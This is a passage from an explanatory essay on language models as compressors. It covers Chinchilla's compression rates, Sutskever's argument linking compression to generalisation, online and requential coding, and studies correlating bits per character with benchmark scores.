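The test did little to reward recognising what a picture shows. A patch of 32 by 64 pixels shows only a fragment of a scene, and joining the rows end to end puts a whole row of characters between each pixel and the one above it. Recognising an object might also save very few bits. If knowing that a patch shows a dog's ear saved 20 bits, the rate for that patch would improve by about 0.1 percentage points, because the patch contains 16,384 bits. Most of the available saving comes from the similarity of neighbouring pixels. The results therefore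 show that a text model can find short-range regularities in unfamiliar data, which is a real and surprising kind of generality, but they give almost no evidence about whether it could learn what a picture shows. On the modelling reading, the process that generates a photograph includes objects, light and a camera, and nothing in these results suggests that Chinchilla came close to modelling it.

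### How much model a file can pay for

The rates given so far for Chinchilla leave out the size of its weights. The largest model's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so its adjusted rate, which counts them, is 14,008% on one gigabyte of Wikipedia. The smallest model's adjusted rate is 211%, so its weights and the compressed text together are still more than twice the size of the original file.

Chinchilla would have to compress far more text than that before the space it saved exceeded the size of its weights. If the rates in the table held for any amount of similar text, the best choice among LZMA2 and the three Chinchilla models would change with the amount of text as follows.

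| Amount of text | Smallest total size |
|---|---|
| Up to about 17 GB | LZMA2 |
| 17 GB to 1.1 TB | Chinchilla, 1 billion weights |
| 1.1 TB to 6.6 TB | Chinchilla, 7 billion weights |
| More than 6.6 TB | Chinchilla, 70 billion weights |

The last step, from 7 to 70 billion weights, adds 126 gigabytes to the package and lowers the raw rate by only 1.9 percentage points. Offsetting the added size takes 6.6 terabytes of text, more than for any earlier step.

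Delétang and colleagues couldn't run Chinchilla on terabytes of data, so they tested the idea with small Transformers on the first 10 million, 100 million and one billion bytes of Wikipedia. For each file, the adjusted rate improved as the models got bigger, up to a point, and then got worse. The best model size was larger for larger files. AI companies have found that increasing a model's size together with its training data keeps lowering log loss, but log loss doesn't include the size of the weights. When the weights count toward the compressed size, as they do under the rules of the Hutter Prize, every amount of data has a model size beyond which extra weights add more bytes than they save.

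The adjusted rate counts the model's weights along with the compressed data, so a bigger model can have a worse adjusted rate without predicting worse. The raw rate is more relevant to a company that runs one model for millions of people, because it stores the weights only once. The adjusted rate is a stricter measure of how much a model has learned from a fixed amount of data.

The researchers also tested tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens before a model reads it. A tokeniser is itself a lossless compressor, because it replaces common strings of characters with single symbols. Switching from single characters to a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens improved the rate of a Transformer with 200,000 weights from 22.9% to 19.3%, but worsened that of one with 38 million weights from 6.4% to 9.0%. A large vocabulary fits more text into the context but makes each prediction harder, since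 there are more tokens to choose between. These figures are useful only for comparison with each other, because the paper's main results give a 200,000-weight Transformer a rate of 30.9% on the same file, and a rate of 6.4% would put a small model ahead of the largest Chinchilla.

### Later compressors for text

Researchers have since built a series of compressors around language models, mostly for text. *LLMZip*, a paper by Valmeekam and colleagues that appeared a few months before the DeepMind paper, compares three ways of turning a model's predictions into a file. The first is Shannon's guessing game with Llama as the guesser. The model ranks all possible next tokens, the program records the rank of the correct one, and an ordinary compressor shrinks the list of ranks. On the first of ten batches of Wikipedia text, this took 1.05 bits per character. The ranks don't record the model's probabilities,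 so a near-certain first choice is stored the same way as one that was barely ahead of the second.

The second method gives each token its own code based on its probability, and it took 0.82 bits per character. It wastes space because each code must be a whole number of bits, so even a token with a probability of 99% takes up a full bit. Arithmetic coding avoids this rounding and took 0.69 bits per character. The best earlier result the researchers could find for this Wikipedia text was 1.2 bits per character. A relative of the programs that win the Hutter Prize achieved it without the 14 gigabytes of weights that the language model uses.

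Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues asked when such a compressor would save money in *Waiting to Decompress*, a paper for a database conference in January 2026. They tested open models with up to 8 billion weights on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia text and 100 megabytes of Python code. They did not count the weights, assuming that whoever decompresses the file already has them. The models more than doubled the compression that traditional programs achieved on Wikipedia, but even the cheapest of the competitive models cost over a hundred times as much to run as the most expensive traditional program.

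At current prices for cloud storage and computing, a company would have to store the compressed data for 10 years before the savings covered the cost of compressing it. It would take 120 years to save money compared with using a traditional compressor. Kipf and colleagues think falling hardware costs could make the method worthwhile within a decade.

They also note that the decoder must reproduce the model's probabilities exactly, which is hard in practice because a GPU's rounding errors can change when it processes a different number of pieces at once. A tiny difference can make the decoder pick the wrong token, and the rest of the piece is then likely to be wrong too. The models behind chatbots can therefore compress data losslessly only under tightly controlled conditions.

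Larger models keep lowering the raw rate. Badger and Neligeorge cite results of 0.54 bits per byte for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.55 for DeepSeek-V3 on excerpts from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Shannon's lower estimate for English was 0.6 bits per letter. But the Pile came out in 2020, so either model may have trained on parts of it, and these results don't show that English is more predictable than he thought.

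Badger and Neligeorge want to estimate entropy with less computation. They add a second network that reads the whole passage, including the tokens still to be predicted, and condenses it into a short list of numbers. The compressor stores this list and uses it to help predict each token. In a typical set-up, the list has 64 numbers for every 1,024 tokens. At eight bits per number, storing it adds half a bit per token, but it can save more than that if the numbers record the parts of the passage that are hardest to guess. With models of 75 to 250 million weights, the researchers report better compression than ordinary language models achieve with the same amount of training.

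The resulting model can't generate text one token at a time, because the list has to come from a passage that already exists. Mazor and colleagues proved that an efficient compressor need not yield an efficient predictor, using data built from cryptographic functions. This model shows a gap between compression and prediction on ordinary web pages, because a compressor can read ahead in the text, which a chatbot can't do.

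## Sutskever's argument that training a network finds a short description

In "An Observation on Generalization", an August 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, argued that training a large network amounts to searching for a short description of its data. However, the weights of the largest Chinchilla model take up 140 times as much space as the Wikipedia text it compressed. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reports that Sutskever couldn't discuss much of OpenAI's current research, so he presented ideas that had guided him since 2016. The LessWrong post *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* contains a transcript of the talk.

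### Learning without answers

In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer, such as the label "cat" for a photograph. Sutskever pointed out that if a network makes few errors on its training examples, and has fewer degrees of freedom than there are examples, it is guaranteed to make few errors on new examples from the same source.

Unsupervised learning uses examples without answers. Engineers train a network to predict text, then want it to translate or to judge whether a review is favourable. Sutskever said he had never seen a satisfying mathematical account of why optimising one objective should help with another.

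He did know of one special case of unsupervised learning where he could make such an argument. If you have a set of English sentences and a set of French ones, with no translations, you can look for a function that makes the English sentences statistically similar to the French ones. Long sentences constrain the function so tightly that you might almost recover the correct translation. The same idea lets codebreakers solve simple substitution ciphers. Sutskever wanted an argument that also covered ordinary unsupervised learning, and he found it in compression.

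### Compressing two files together

Let X be a large body of unlabeled text and Y a small file of film reviews marked good or bad. Suppose a very good compressor shrinks X to 1,000,000 bits and Y to 10,000. Compressing the two files together might give 1,004,000 bits. The 6,000 bits saved measure what the files share, perhaps the ways English expresses approval. Theorists call this quantity algorithmic mutual information.

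The perfect compressor here is the shortest program that outputs the data. It would find all the shared structure, because any structure it missed would allow a shorter program. By the same reasoning as in the Solomonoff bound, it can't be much longer than the output of any ordinary compressor. Sutskever uses "regret" for how far a compressor falls short of the best possible one. If regret is low, nobody could have got much more help from X, even if X is noise and offers no help at all.

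The most natural formal version uses the shortest program that outputs Y when given X. In the example, that program is about 4,000 bits long. But engineers had no good way to condition a network on a whole training corpus, so Sutskever used a result he stated without proof, that compressing X and Y together is just as good. The shortest program for both is about as long as the shortest program for X plus the shortest program for Y given X. Training a network on both files to reduce the total log loss is a practical version of this joint compression, because the total log loss is the code length.

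### Gradient descent as a search over programs

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Sutskever proposed training a neural network instead. A neural network is a circuit, and a circuit is a small computer whose program is its weights. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, therefore searches through programs. A bigger network can run more programs, so Sutskever concluded that bigger networks come closer to the ideal compressor. He thought this also explained why new network designs rarely help, since an old design can usually simulate the new one. The Transformer was an exception because the recurrent networks before it had to fit everything they had processed into a small internal state.

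But gradient descent doesn't try every program. It starts from random weights and follows the slope of the loss. *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* describes an objection from the audience that the order of the data also affects the result of training but hardly matters to the shortest program. And a network whose code is within 1% of the ideal might still have found none of the 6,000 shared bits. Sutskever's guarantee covers the perfect compressor, and extending it to real networks requires evidence.

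He didn't think GPT models could supply that evidence, because you can explain their behaviour without mentioning compression. They learn which text tends to follow which on the internet, so they continue a pattern when given one. He turned instead to Image GPT, a 2020 OpenAI project that trained a Transformer to predict each pixel of an image from the pixels before it, without labels. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the activations of one layer to name what the image showed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, models that predicted pixels better also gave better classifiers, and the approach eventually reached 99% accuracy. On ImageNet, which is harder, it fell slightly short of the best results of the time.

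In this case, learning regularities in pixels did help with labels, as joint compression predicts. Chinchilla's results on photographs gave no such evidence, but the model was trained only on text. Sutskever admitted that his theory doesn't explain why a *linear* classifier is enough.

### The last page of a detective novel

Sutskever had given a less technical version of the argument in March 2023, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. It was recorded the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he mentions Chiang's essay but draws the opposite lesson. He says that text is a "projection of the world" and that anyone who compresses it really well "must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it".

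Sutskever gives the example of a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective is about to name the criminal, and a reader has to have followed the clues to predict the next word well. Sutskever says GPT-4's main advantage over the earlier ChatGPT is that it predicts the next word more accurately, and that better prediction means more understanding.

Suppose a mystery novel has six suspects. A predictor that assigns them equal probability needs 2.6 bits to encode the culprit's name, while one that has worked out the answer with 95% confidence needs 0.07. Solving the mystery saves 2.5 bits of the roughly 500,000 needed to encode the whole novel at one bit per character. Understanding the plot does lower the loss, so Sutskever is right that training rewards it. But the saving is so small that a lower average loss doesn't show that a model can solve mysteries, since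 the model may just have become better at predicting punctuation. A model could also save part of the 2.5 bits by learning that novelists rarely make the most obvious suspect guilty.

Some of his other examples rest on observation. Before the first GPT, OpenAI trained a small recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its artificial neurons came to track whether a review was positive or negative, though nobody had labelled the reviews. Sutskever also says that networks trained only on text can tell you that red is more like orange than like blue. Both examples show networks extracting something that nobody asked for, though not that they extract *all* the secrets in their data. He adds that predicting text doesn't specify how an assistant should behave, so engineers have to teach that in post-training. Hutter's AIXI similarly needs a reward as well as a predictor.

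Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, object to equating compression with understanding. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue by writing it in shorthand, but would have learned nothing new about the planets. Queloz and Beckmann argue that understanding consists of a mental model of how the parts of a subject depend on one another. Such a model makes prediction possible, and prediction makes compression possible, so they call compression the "shadow" of understanding. Their objection defeats the claim that compression is understanding, but compression can still be evidence of understanding because understanding makes it possible.

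### Rae's "Compression for AGI"

Jack Rae, a team lead at OpenAI who had earlier led DeepMind's language model research, made a similar case in "Compression for AGI", a Stanford seminar talk on 27 February 2023. The abstract, which Fu sent out that day in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77* (2023), says that models which compress their source data better "learn more fundamental and general capabilities from it". This is a causal version of the evidence claim. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that summarises the talk, attributes to Rae the stronger identity claim that compression is a synonym for intelligence.

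Rae also proposed measuring a network's compression by the area under its training loss curve, which is the length of an online code. This measure doesn't count the network's weights.

### Ten thousand labels and a million weights

Sutskever acknowledged in his talk that a full description of the data has to include the network's weights. For a network trained on as much text as Llama, the weights add little to the description's length. But when the data set is small, they can be much larger than the data. Even for Llama, the size of the weights is only an upper limit on the information in them, and the function they compute might have a far shorter description.

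Suppose the sender and receiver both have 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits, and only the sender knows which digit each picture shows. Without a predictor, each label takes 3.32 bits, or 33,219 in all. A network with a million weights could predict the labels, but sending the weights at 32 bits each would take 32 million bits. Online coding avoids sending the weights, because both sides train the network on the labels already sent. The losses in this table are invented.

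| Labels sent | Network trained on | Bits per label | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | nothing | 3.32 | 332 |
| 101 to 1,000 | first 100 | 1.00 | 900 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | first 1,000 | 0.30 | 2,700 |
| All | | | 3,932 |

The code is 3,932 bits, 12% of the original length, plus a short training program. The number of bits is the area under the curve when bits per label are plotted against the number of labels sent. The receiver can finish training on the last batch and end up with the same network as the sender, so the 3,932 bits and the training program also describe all million weights.

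In 2018 Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier used this method in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. They found that networks with far more parameters than training examples could still compress the labels of standard image datasets, even when the code length included everything the receiver needs. Methods that encoded the weights directly gave much longer codes. Having many weights therefore doesn't by itself make a network a long description.

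Online coding works less well as a measure of what a language model has learned. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) note that the code's length includes both the entropy of the data and the divergence the network adds while it is still learning. With text, the entropy part keeps growing after the network has almost stopped learning, so the online code for Llama's training text would be far longer than the weights and useless as a compressed version of the model.

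Researchers often subtract the bits that the finished network would need to encode the same data. If the finished digit network needed 0.2 bits per label, or 2,000 bits in total, that would leave 1,932 bits for the network itself. Qiu and colleagues point out that this is only an estimate, because nobody can rebuild the network from those 1,932 bits.

### Sending only the teacher's choices

Requential coding starts from the observation that a network would learn about as much from another random sample from the same source as from its original training set. A teacher network trains on real data. The student, which is the network to be compressed, trains on data it generates itself, and the teacher selects which of those samples to use.

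The sender and receiver have identical copies of the student and the same random seed, so they can generate the same numbered list of candidate samples. The sender uses the teacher to choose one, by a rule that makes the chosen sample statistically the same as one the teacher would have produced, and sends only its number. Both sides train their copies of the student on that sample and repeat the process. The receiver never needs the teacher or the real data.

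Suppose the teacher has learned that a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten, while the student still thinks the coin is fair and so proposes heads and tails equally often. In the simplest version of the rule, the sender always accepts heads but accepts tails only one time in nine, so 90% of the accepted tosses are heads. For a long run of tosses, an efficient code for the sender's choices takes about 0.53 bits per toss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. The table compares this with online coding, which sends the exact results.

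| Student's probability for heads | Requential coding (bits per toss) | Online coding (bits per toss) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

Once the student's predictions match the teacher's, the requential code grows only by a few bits of overhead per message. Qiu and colleagues make this overhead negligible by treating a large batch, typically a million tokens or more, as a single sample. They also shorten the code by averaging the teacher's recent weights, which removes noise that the student would otherwise have to match. Every so often, they reset the teacher to a copy of the student and train it briefly until it regains its previous loss, which usually leaves it closer to the student than before.

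Nobody can send a large network this way in practice, because the sender would have to search through too many candidates. If the divergence were 0.05 bits per token, the sender would need about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates for a batch of a million tokens. The researchers can calculate the length of the code without producing it. They draw the student's training samples directly from the teacher, which has the same statistical effect, and add up the divergences. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training.

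### Why a larger network can have a shorter code

Qiu and colleagues trained Transformers with 100 million weights on two billion tokens each of web text split into characters, web text split into ordinary tokens, and small images. In each case the online code was longer than 400 megabytes, the size of the weights at 32 bits each. The requential code was shorter than 50 megabytes, the size of the weights at four bits each, which is roughly the limit for rounding off finished weights without much loss of accuracy. When they trained models of different sizes on 20 tokens per weight, the requential code came to about one bit per weight, and the number of bits per weight fell as models grew.

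They also measured how many bits it took to reach the final loss of their smallest model. That number fell as they increased the number of weights by two orders of magnitude. A larger network learns more from each token, so it needs fewer choices from the teacher to reach the same loss. Averaging the predictions of up to eight networks also shortened the code. These results support the weak step in Sutskever's argument, because a network with more weights can have a shorter description than an equally good predictor with fewer. Qiu and colleagues caution that larger networks also use more computation during decompression, and that smaller ones might compress further if they used as much.

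A short code matters because it limits how much a model could have memorised. Qiu and colleagues use a theorem that bounds the loss on new text by the training loss plus a penalty. The first term of the penalty is the code length per training token multiplied by the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 10.8 for their tokeniser. With 20 training tokens per weight, a code of four bits per weight comes to 0.2 bits per token, which makes this term 2.2 bits. At one bit per weight, it is 0.54 bits. A second term adds to both figures. The guarantee is therefore tighter for the larger models, as Sutskever's analogy with supervised learning would require.

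The same calculation can be used to detect memorisation when data repeats. The researchers trained a model several times over on 100 million tokens, and its training loss kept falling. But its code grew so quickly that the bound on the model's loss on new text was best after about one pass. They also trained a model once on five billion tokens of each of several kinds of data. Random strings and simple repeating strings gave the shortest codes, images gave longer ones, and text gave the longest. The measure thus separates learnable structure from randomness, which is close to Fortnow's distinction between concentrate and water.

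Requential coding describes the student, which only approximates the teacher. The code also never gets shorter when the student forgets something, so the real amount of information may be lower than the code length. But a description tens of megabytes long is far longer than Kepler's three laws. Queloz and Beckmann expect this of systems trained only to predict. They argue that people prefer a few simple principles partly because they have to explain and teach what they know, whereas a network is under no such pressure and tends towards what they call opaque understanding.

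### Whether training prefers simple functions

Other research also suggests that networks favour simple functions. Qiu and colleagues cite experiments in which networks learn the simplest patterns first and more complex ones later. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that next-token prediction can favour simple predictors inferred from the examples in a prompt.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren et al., 2026), a survey of theories about language models, reports a theorem about something like Sutskever's joint compression. The theorem limits the average gap between training error and real error across several tasks, based on the length of a single code for all the tasks' models. Suppose there are ten tasks with 10,000 examples each. If each task's model needs its own 2,000-bit code, the theorem allows a gap of up to 26 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If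 the models share an 1,800-bit core and each needs only 200 more bits, the limit falls to about 11 points. The original number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. The theorem shows that a short joint code would be valuable, but not that training finds one.

Gan and colleagues also describe evidence to the contrary. One study found that memorisation is more common than researchers thought and will probably get worse as models grow. Another found that the number of facts a model can store rises in proportion to its size. A list of unrelated facts has no short description, so a network that stores more of them is not computing a simpler function. These findings are compatible with the results on prequential coding, which come mostly from a single pass through the data, whereas real training sets repeat some passages thousands of times.

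"Simple" also means simple for a network that learns by gradient descent, which is different from having a short program. The digits of π have a very short program, but a network that had only partly learned it would probably predict the next digit no better than chance, leaving gradient descent no slope in the loss to follow. Training can find a short description only where partial progress towards it improves prediction, so researchers need experiments to determine which rules it finds.

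In late 2025, Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing".

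## Compression rates and benchmark scores across 31 models

If Sutskever is right that compressing text well means extracting what lies behind it, models that compress text better should also score higher on tests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the first broad measurement of this in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They measured how well 31 publicly downloadable language models compressed recent text and compared the results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks. The better compressors scored higher, and the results lay close to a straight line.

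### Bits per character on new text

Huang and colleagues measure compression in bits per character, which is a model's total log loss on a text divided by the number of characters in it. Bits per token would mislead, because each company's tokeniser splits text differently. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that on Wikipedia articles from 2023, the Chinese model ChatGLM3 needed 2.70 bits per token and Alibaba's Qwen 2.75, which makes ChatGLM3 look slightly better. But Qwen's tokens are longer on average, and it needed 0.62 bits per character to ChatGLM3's 0.67.

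The text in the 31-model study dates from June to October 2023 and consists of 131 million characters of web pages from the public archive Common Crawl, 98 million of computer code (mostly Python) from GitHub, and 101 million from mathematics papers on the preprint site arXiv. Every model predicted the text with a window of 1,900 tokens, which was long enough for all the benchmark questions and gave no advantage to models built for long documents.

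A model can't have memorised pages written after its training ended, so a low figure on them has to come from patterns it learned elsewhere, except where the pages repeat older text such as licences and quotations. But some of the 31 models, such as AI21's Jamba, came out in 2024, so their training data could include web pages from autumn 2023.

Li and colleagues measured how compression varies with the date of the text, using monthly versions of 500 Wikipedia articles from 2017 to 2023. The largest model in Meta's first LLaMA series, trained mostly on text from 2017 to 2020, compressed the versions up to 2022 to about 3.6% of their size and the 2023 versions to 4.7%. For the smallest LLaMA, the rate rose only from 7.4% to 7.8%. The larger model apparently benefited more from memorized text. The test probably understates the effect, because the 2023 versions still contain many old sentences.

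### A nearly straight line

The 12 benchmarks cover general knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. Huang and colleagues matched each area with the kind of text closest to it, then calculated the correlation between bits per character and the average score. A correlation of −1 would mean that every model lay exactly on a downward-sloping line, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship.

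| Area | Text compressed | Benchmarks | Models in the fit | Correlation | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | 5 | 19 | −0.94 | 1.9 |
| Programming | Code | 3 | 28 | −0.94 | 4.0 |
| Mathematics | Papers | 4 | 19 | −0.95 | 3.1 |

Averaged over all three areas, the correlation is −0.93 and the typical error is 3.1 points. These figures come from at most 19 models, because the models built for code or mathematics took only the tests in their own area.

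In the knowledge area, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights used 0.612 bits per character and averaged 51.1 on the benchmarks. The version with 70 billion used 0.527 bits and averaged 63.1. A line fitted to all 19 models has about the same slope, with scores roughly 1.4 points higher for every hundredth of a bit fewer. The measurement is precise enough to detect differences that small, since repeated samples of web text changed a model's figure by only about 0.002 bits.

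Huang and colleagues call the linear correlation "a universal principle". They measure intelligence by average benchmark score, as is common in industry, so their study can support the evidence claim only in that sense of the word.

### When the text doesn't match the test

The correlation between compression and benchmark scores depends on the text being compressed. It was much weaker when the text did not match the skill tested, as with mathematics scores and web pages or knowledge scores and GitHub code. MMLU, a large set of exam questions in many subjects, had a correlation of −0.93 with compression of textbooks and −0.89 with compression of web pages, which match it only partly. For a benchmark in which models solve school mathematics problems by writing short programs, scores correlated more strongly with compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers than with compression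 of either alone.

Photographs and sound recordings would be a poor choice of data to compress for comparison with any of these benchmarks. Every model that Li and colleagues tested on such data made it larger. Llama 2 70B nearly doubled the size of the images, although gzip shrank them. The DeepMind experiment gave Chinchilla each pixel as an ordinary character, whereas Li and colleagues used special tokens for raw bytes, which are probably rare in text.

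The correlation between compression and MMLU score also depends on how the questions are asked. Huang and colleagues left out the multiple-choice options and checked which answer each model rated most probable. When they included the options, as is usual, the correlation was markedly weaker. Scores rose by about 20 points on average for the Qwen models and those of 01.AI, another Chinese company, but fell by 14 for Falcon 7B. Practice at multiple-choice tests can raise a model's score a great deal without improving how well it compresses web pages.

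The largest exception was in mathematics. Qwen 72B averaged 58.1 on the mathematics benchmarks, while Jamba and Llemma 34B, which compressed mathematics papers almost equally well, averaged 42.7 and 42.3. To check whether the benchmarks had been in the models' training data, the researchers looked at the fifth of the tokens in each question to which a model gave the lowest probabilities. If even those tokens are fairly probable, the question was probably in the training data. The test suggested that the Qwen models had probably been trained on practice questions from two of the mathematics benchmarks and test questions from one. The researchers left all three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit.

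Removing points far from a line always improves the correlation, but here separate evidence supported removing them. There was no such evidence for removing DeepSeek's code models, which consistently scored above the programming line. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek trained them on private data resembling the tests, but they could not check this and kept the models in. A model could score above the line because its training data included the answers, or because it is better at programming than its code length suggests.

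### Whether size explains both

Larger models usually have lower loss and higher scores, so a correlation across models from 1.3 to 72 billion weights might reflect little more than their size. The study lists every model's figures, so readers can repeat the calculation using only models with 6 to 7 billion weights.

| Area | Correlation, all sizes | Correlation, 6–7 billion weights | Models of that size |
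|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | −0.94 | −0.81 | 7 |
| Programming | −0.94 | −0.96 | 10 |
| Mathematics (without Qwen) | −0.95 | −0.94 | 8 |

In programming and mathematics, model size explains very little of the link between compression and scores. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code. With 7 billion weights, this lowered the bits per character on code from 0.354 to 0.268 and raised the average programming score from 13.8 to 32.7. The extra code caused both improvements, but this is a weaker objection than a common cause in size, since models are supposed to gain ability by learning from data.

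Model size explains more of the correlation on knowledge benchmarks. Without Mistral 7B, which compressed best and scored highest, the correlation among the small models weakens to −0.67. Among the six largest models it is only −0.31. Those six score within about two points of each other, so benchmark noise could hide a real relationship, but even then the correlation would be of little use for choosing between them.

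Li and colleagues also ranked seven models of the same size, 7 billion weights, by how well they compressed recent code and by their scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The two rankings differed only in the order of the two Llama models. Rankings by compression of arXiv papers and by scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, agreed less closely, because InternLM was last in compression and fourth on MMLU.

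Several groups have since looked at much smaller differences between models, where the ranking often fails. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained 50 variants of a model with a billion weights and tried to predict which of any two would do better after further training on example answers. They say it is unclear how well perplexity, another way of expressing log loss per token, predicts this among models of the same size. They designed other measures that cut the prediction error by more than half.

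*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports a similar problem among models trained with different amounts of weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Models with lower loss usually reasoned better after fine-tuning, but three of the five groups of models included cases where the model with lower loss did worse. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a wide network with 64 layers had a clearly lower training loss than a narrow one with 256 layers, but did slightly worse on the benchmarks.

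*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tests several ways of varying scarce training text. All of them beat the baseline's average accuracy of 41.0%, but the models ranked differently by loss than by accuracy. The paper still uses loss as its main measure because small models' benchmark scores are too noisy for fine rankings. When the two rankings disagree, either measure may be at fault.

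*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Du and colleagues that a model's performance depends largely on its loss, regardless of its size or the computation used to train it. The paper also tested whether performance could be predicted from the flatness of the loss around the final weights, which some theories link to better generalisation. Among fine-tuned models with the same loss, flatness did not reliably help predict which performed better.

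### A curve for newer code models

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025), Xuyang, Luo and colleagues repeated the programming part of the study with newer models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder. On the original Python tests, they found no clear linear relationship between compression and benchmark scores. They thought the tests were too narrow. They also thought the scores were partly unreliable, because base models often answer in the wrong format and some developers mix practice questions into the pretraining data.

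They assembled a broader set of tests covering several programming languages and four tasks: writing, repairing, explaining and predicting the behaviour of code. They also trained each model briefly on up to 4,995 examples of correctly formatted answers, stopping once at most 1% of its responses were empty. This reduced the number of empty responses from one small model, StarCoder2-3B, on a Python benchmark from 136 to one. They measured compression on 17 million characters from GitHub projects created between May and November 2024, after the models' training data ended.

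Xuyang and colleagues found a logarithmic relationship. Bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score, so each equal step down in code length multiplies the score by the same factor. If one step took a model from 10 to 20 points, the next would take it to 40. Over a short range such a curve looks straight, which is how they explain the earlier result. The curve can't continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100.

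Xuyang and colleagues report an error of 0.057 for the curve and 0.115 for a straight line, though an error in the logarithm of a score may not be comparable with an error in the score itself. The fit was worse for each individual task than for all tasks combined, and worse for the database language SQL than for Python. They say bits per character can't yet be used to calculate a model's ability accurately.

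### After pretraining

All 31 models in the original study were base models. Huang and colleagues left out chat models because these no longer predict arbitrary text, only answers to requests. They also cite the common belief that a model acquires its intelligence in pretraining and changes little afterwards.

*Float8@2bits* (2026), a paper on storing weights in less space, contains figures that test both parts of this. Rounding a trained model's weights damages it without changing its training data or number of weights. The table shows the effect on Meta's chat model Llama 3.1 8B, with the average over four benchmarks.

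| Bits per weight | Log loss on web text (bits per token) | School mathematics score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.29 | 84.7 | 64.4 |
| 4 | 3.34 | 83.7 | 64.3 |
| 3 | 3.47 | 75.1 | 59.6 |
| 2.2 | 4.17 | 14.6 | 34.2 |

Compression and ability decline together here, even in a chat model. The test is crude, however, because severe rounding harms everything the model does.

Training after pretraining can raise benchmark scores without improving compression. Llama 3.3 70B is a later version of Llama 3.1 70B with the same size and tokeniser. It compresses web text about 1% less well, but its average score on the four benchmarks is 78.9, compared with 75.9 for Llama 3.1. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 41.5 to 50.4, and it also followed instructions better. Its scores in school mathematics and MMLU fell slightly.

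Post-training consists of training on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which engineers reward the model for good answers. Neither aims to improve the model's predictions of web pages, so there is no reason to expect it to compress them better. The Llama comparison doesn't separate the two methods, but it shows that scores can rise substantially while compression of ordinary text gets slightly worse. Compression rates therefore can't track progress from post-training.

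### Measuring systems with tools

A base model's log loss leaves out the search engines, calculators and other programs that chatbots also use. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, propose measuring the whole system by the number of bits it needs to rebuild a target, given its tools and a fixed amount of computation. The value of a tool is then the number of bits it saves.

When the system must reproduce an exact text, the sender uses arithmetic coding. When many outputs would do, the sender has a model generate attempts from numbered random seeds and sends the number of a seed whose output passes. With 32 seeds this takes five bits, plus one to show which method was used. If no attempt passes, the sender encodes the full original with arithmetic coding.

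The simplest experiment used Wikipedia text with every line reversed. A small model needed 2.88 bits per byte, but only 0.74 when the system could restore the lines to their original order first. Another experiment measured how much documents helped a model answer 100 questions. The correct answer took 24.5 bits on average without useful documents and 6.2 with relevant ones. Irrelevant documents saved 3 bits on average, though they made the code longer on 24 of the questions. Counting bits can measure improvements that accuracy would miss. For example, a document that raises the probability of the right answer from one in a million to one in a thousand saves about 10 bits, although the model would still almost never give that answer.

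The chess experiment is less convincing. Predicting the moves in 100 online games took 9.8 bits per move, and a program that listed the legal moves cut this to 6.5. But a chess position typically has around 30 legal moves, so treating them all as equally likely would take only about 5 bits per move. Even with the tool, the system predicted worse than this baseline. A shorter code would show only that the system imitated the players more closely, not that it played better chess.

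In a test with proteins, the system had to generate a sequence that a checking program would accept as belonging to the same family as the original. Letting the system read the reasons for rejection raised its success rate from 68% to 98% and cut the average code from 403 to 28 bits. If a success takes 6 bits, each failure must take more than 1,000, because the sender then transmits the whole sequence. Nearly all of the reduction comes from fewer failures, so in this case the code length adds little information beyond the success rate.

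The result also depends on what counts as a successful reconstruction and how long the system may search. For short stories, a language model judged whether a retelling preserved the original, and the code grew longer as the judge became stricter. Trying 64 summaries instead of one shortened the code from 292 to 128 bits.

Qin and Zhang call their experiments small and exploratory, and warn against extending the numbers to deployed systems. Each experiment compares versions of one system on one task. None tests whether a system with shorter codes is more capable on other tasks, which Huang and colleagues studied in base models. The proposal is a promising way to assess a tool's value, but no evidence so far shows that it measures general ability.

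### What the correlation is good for

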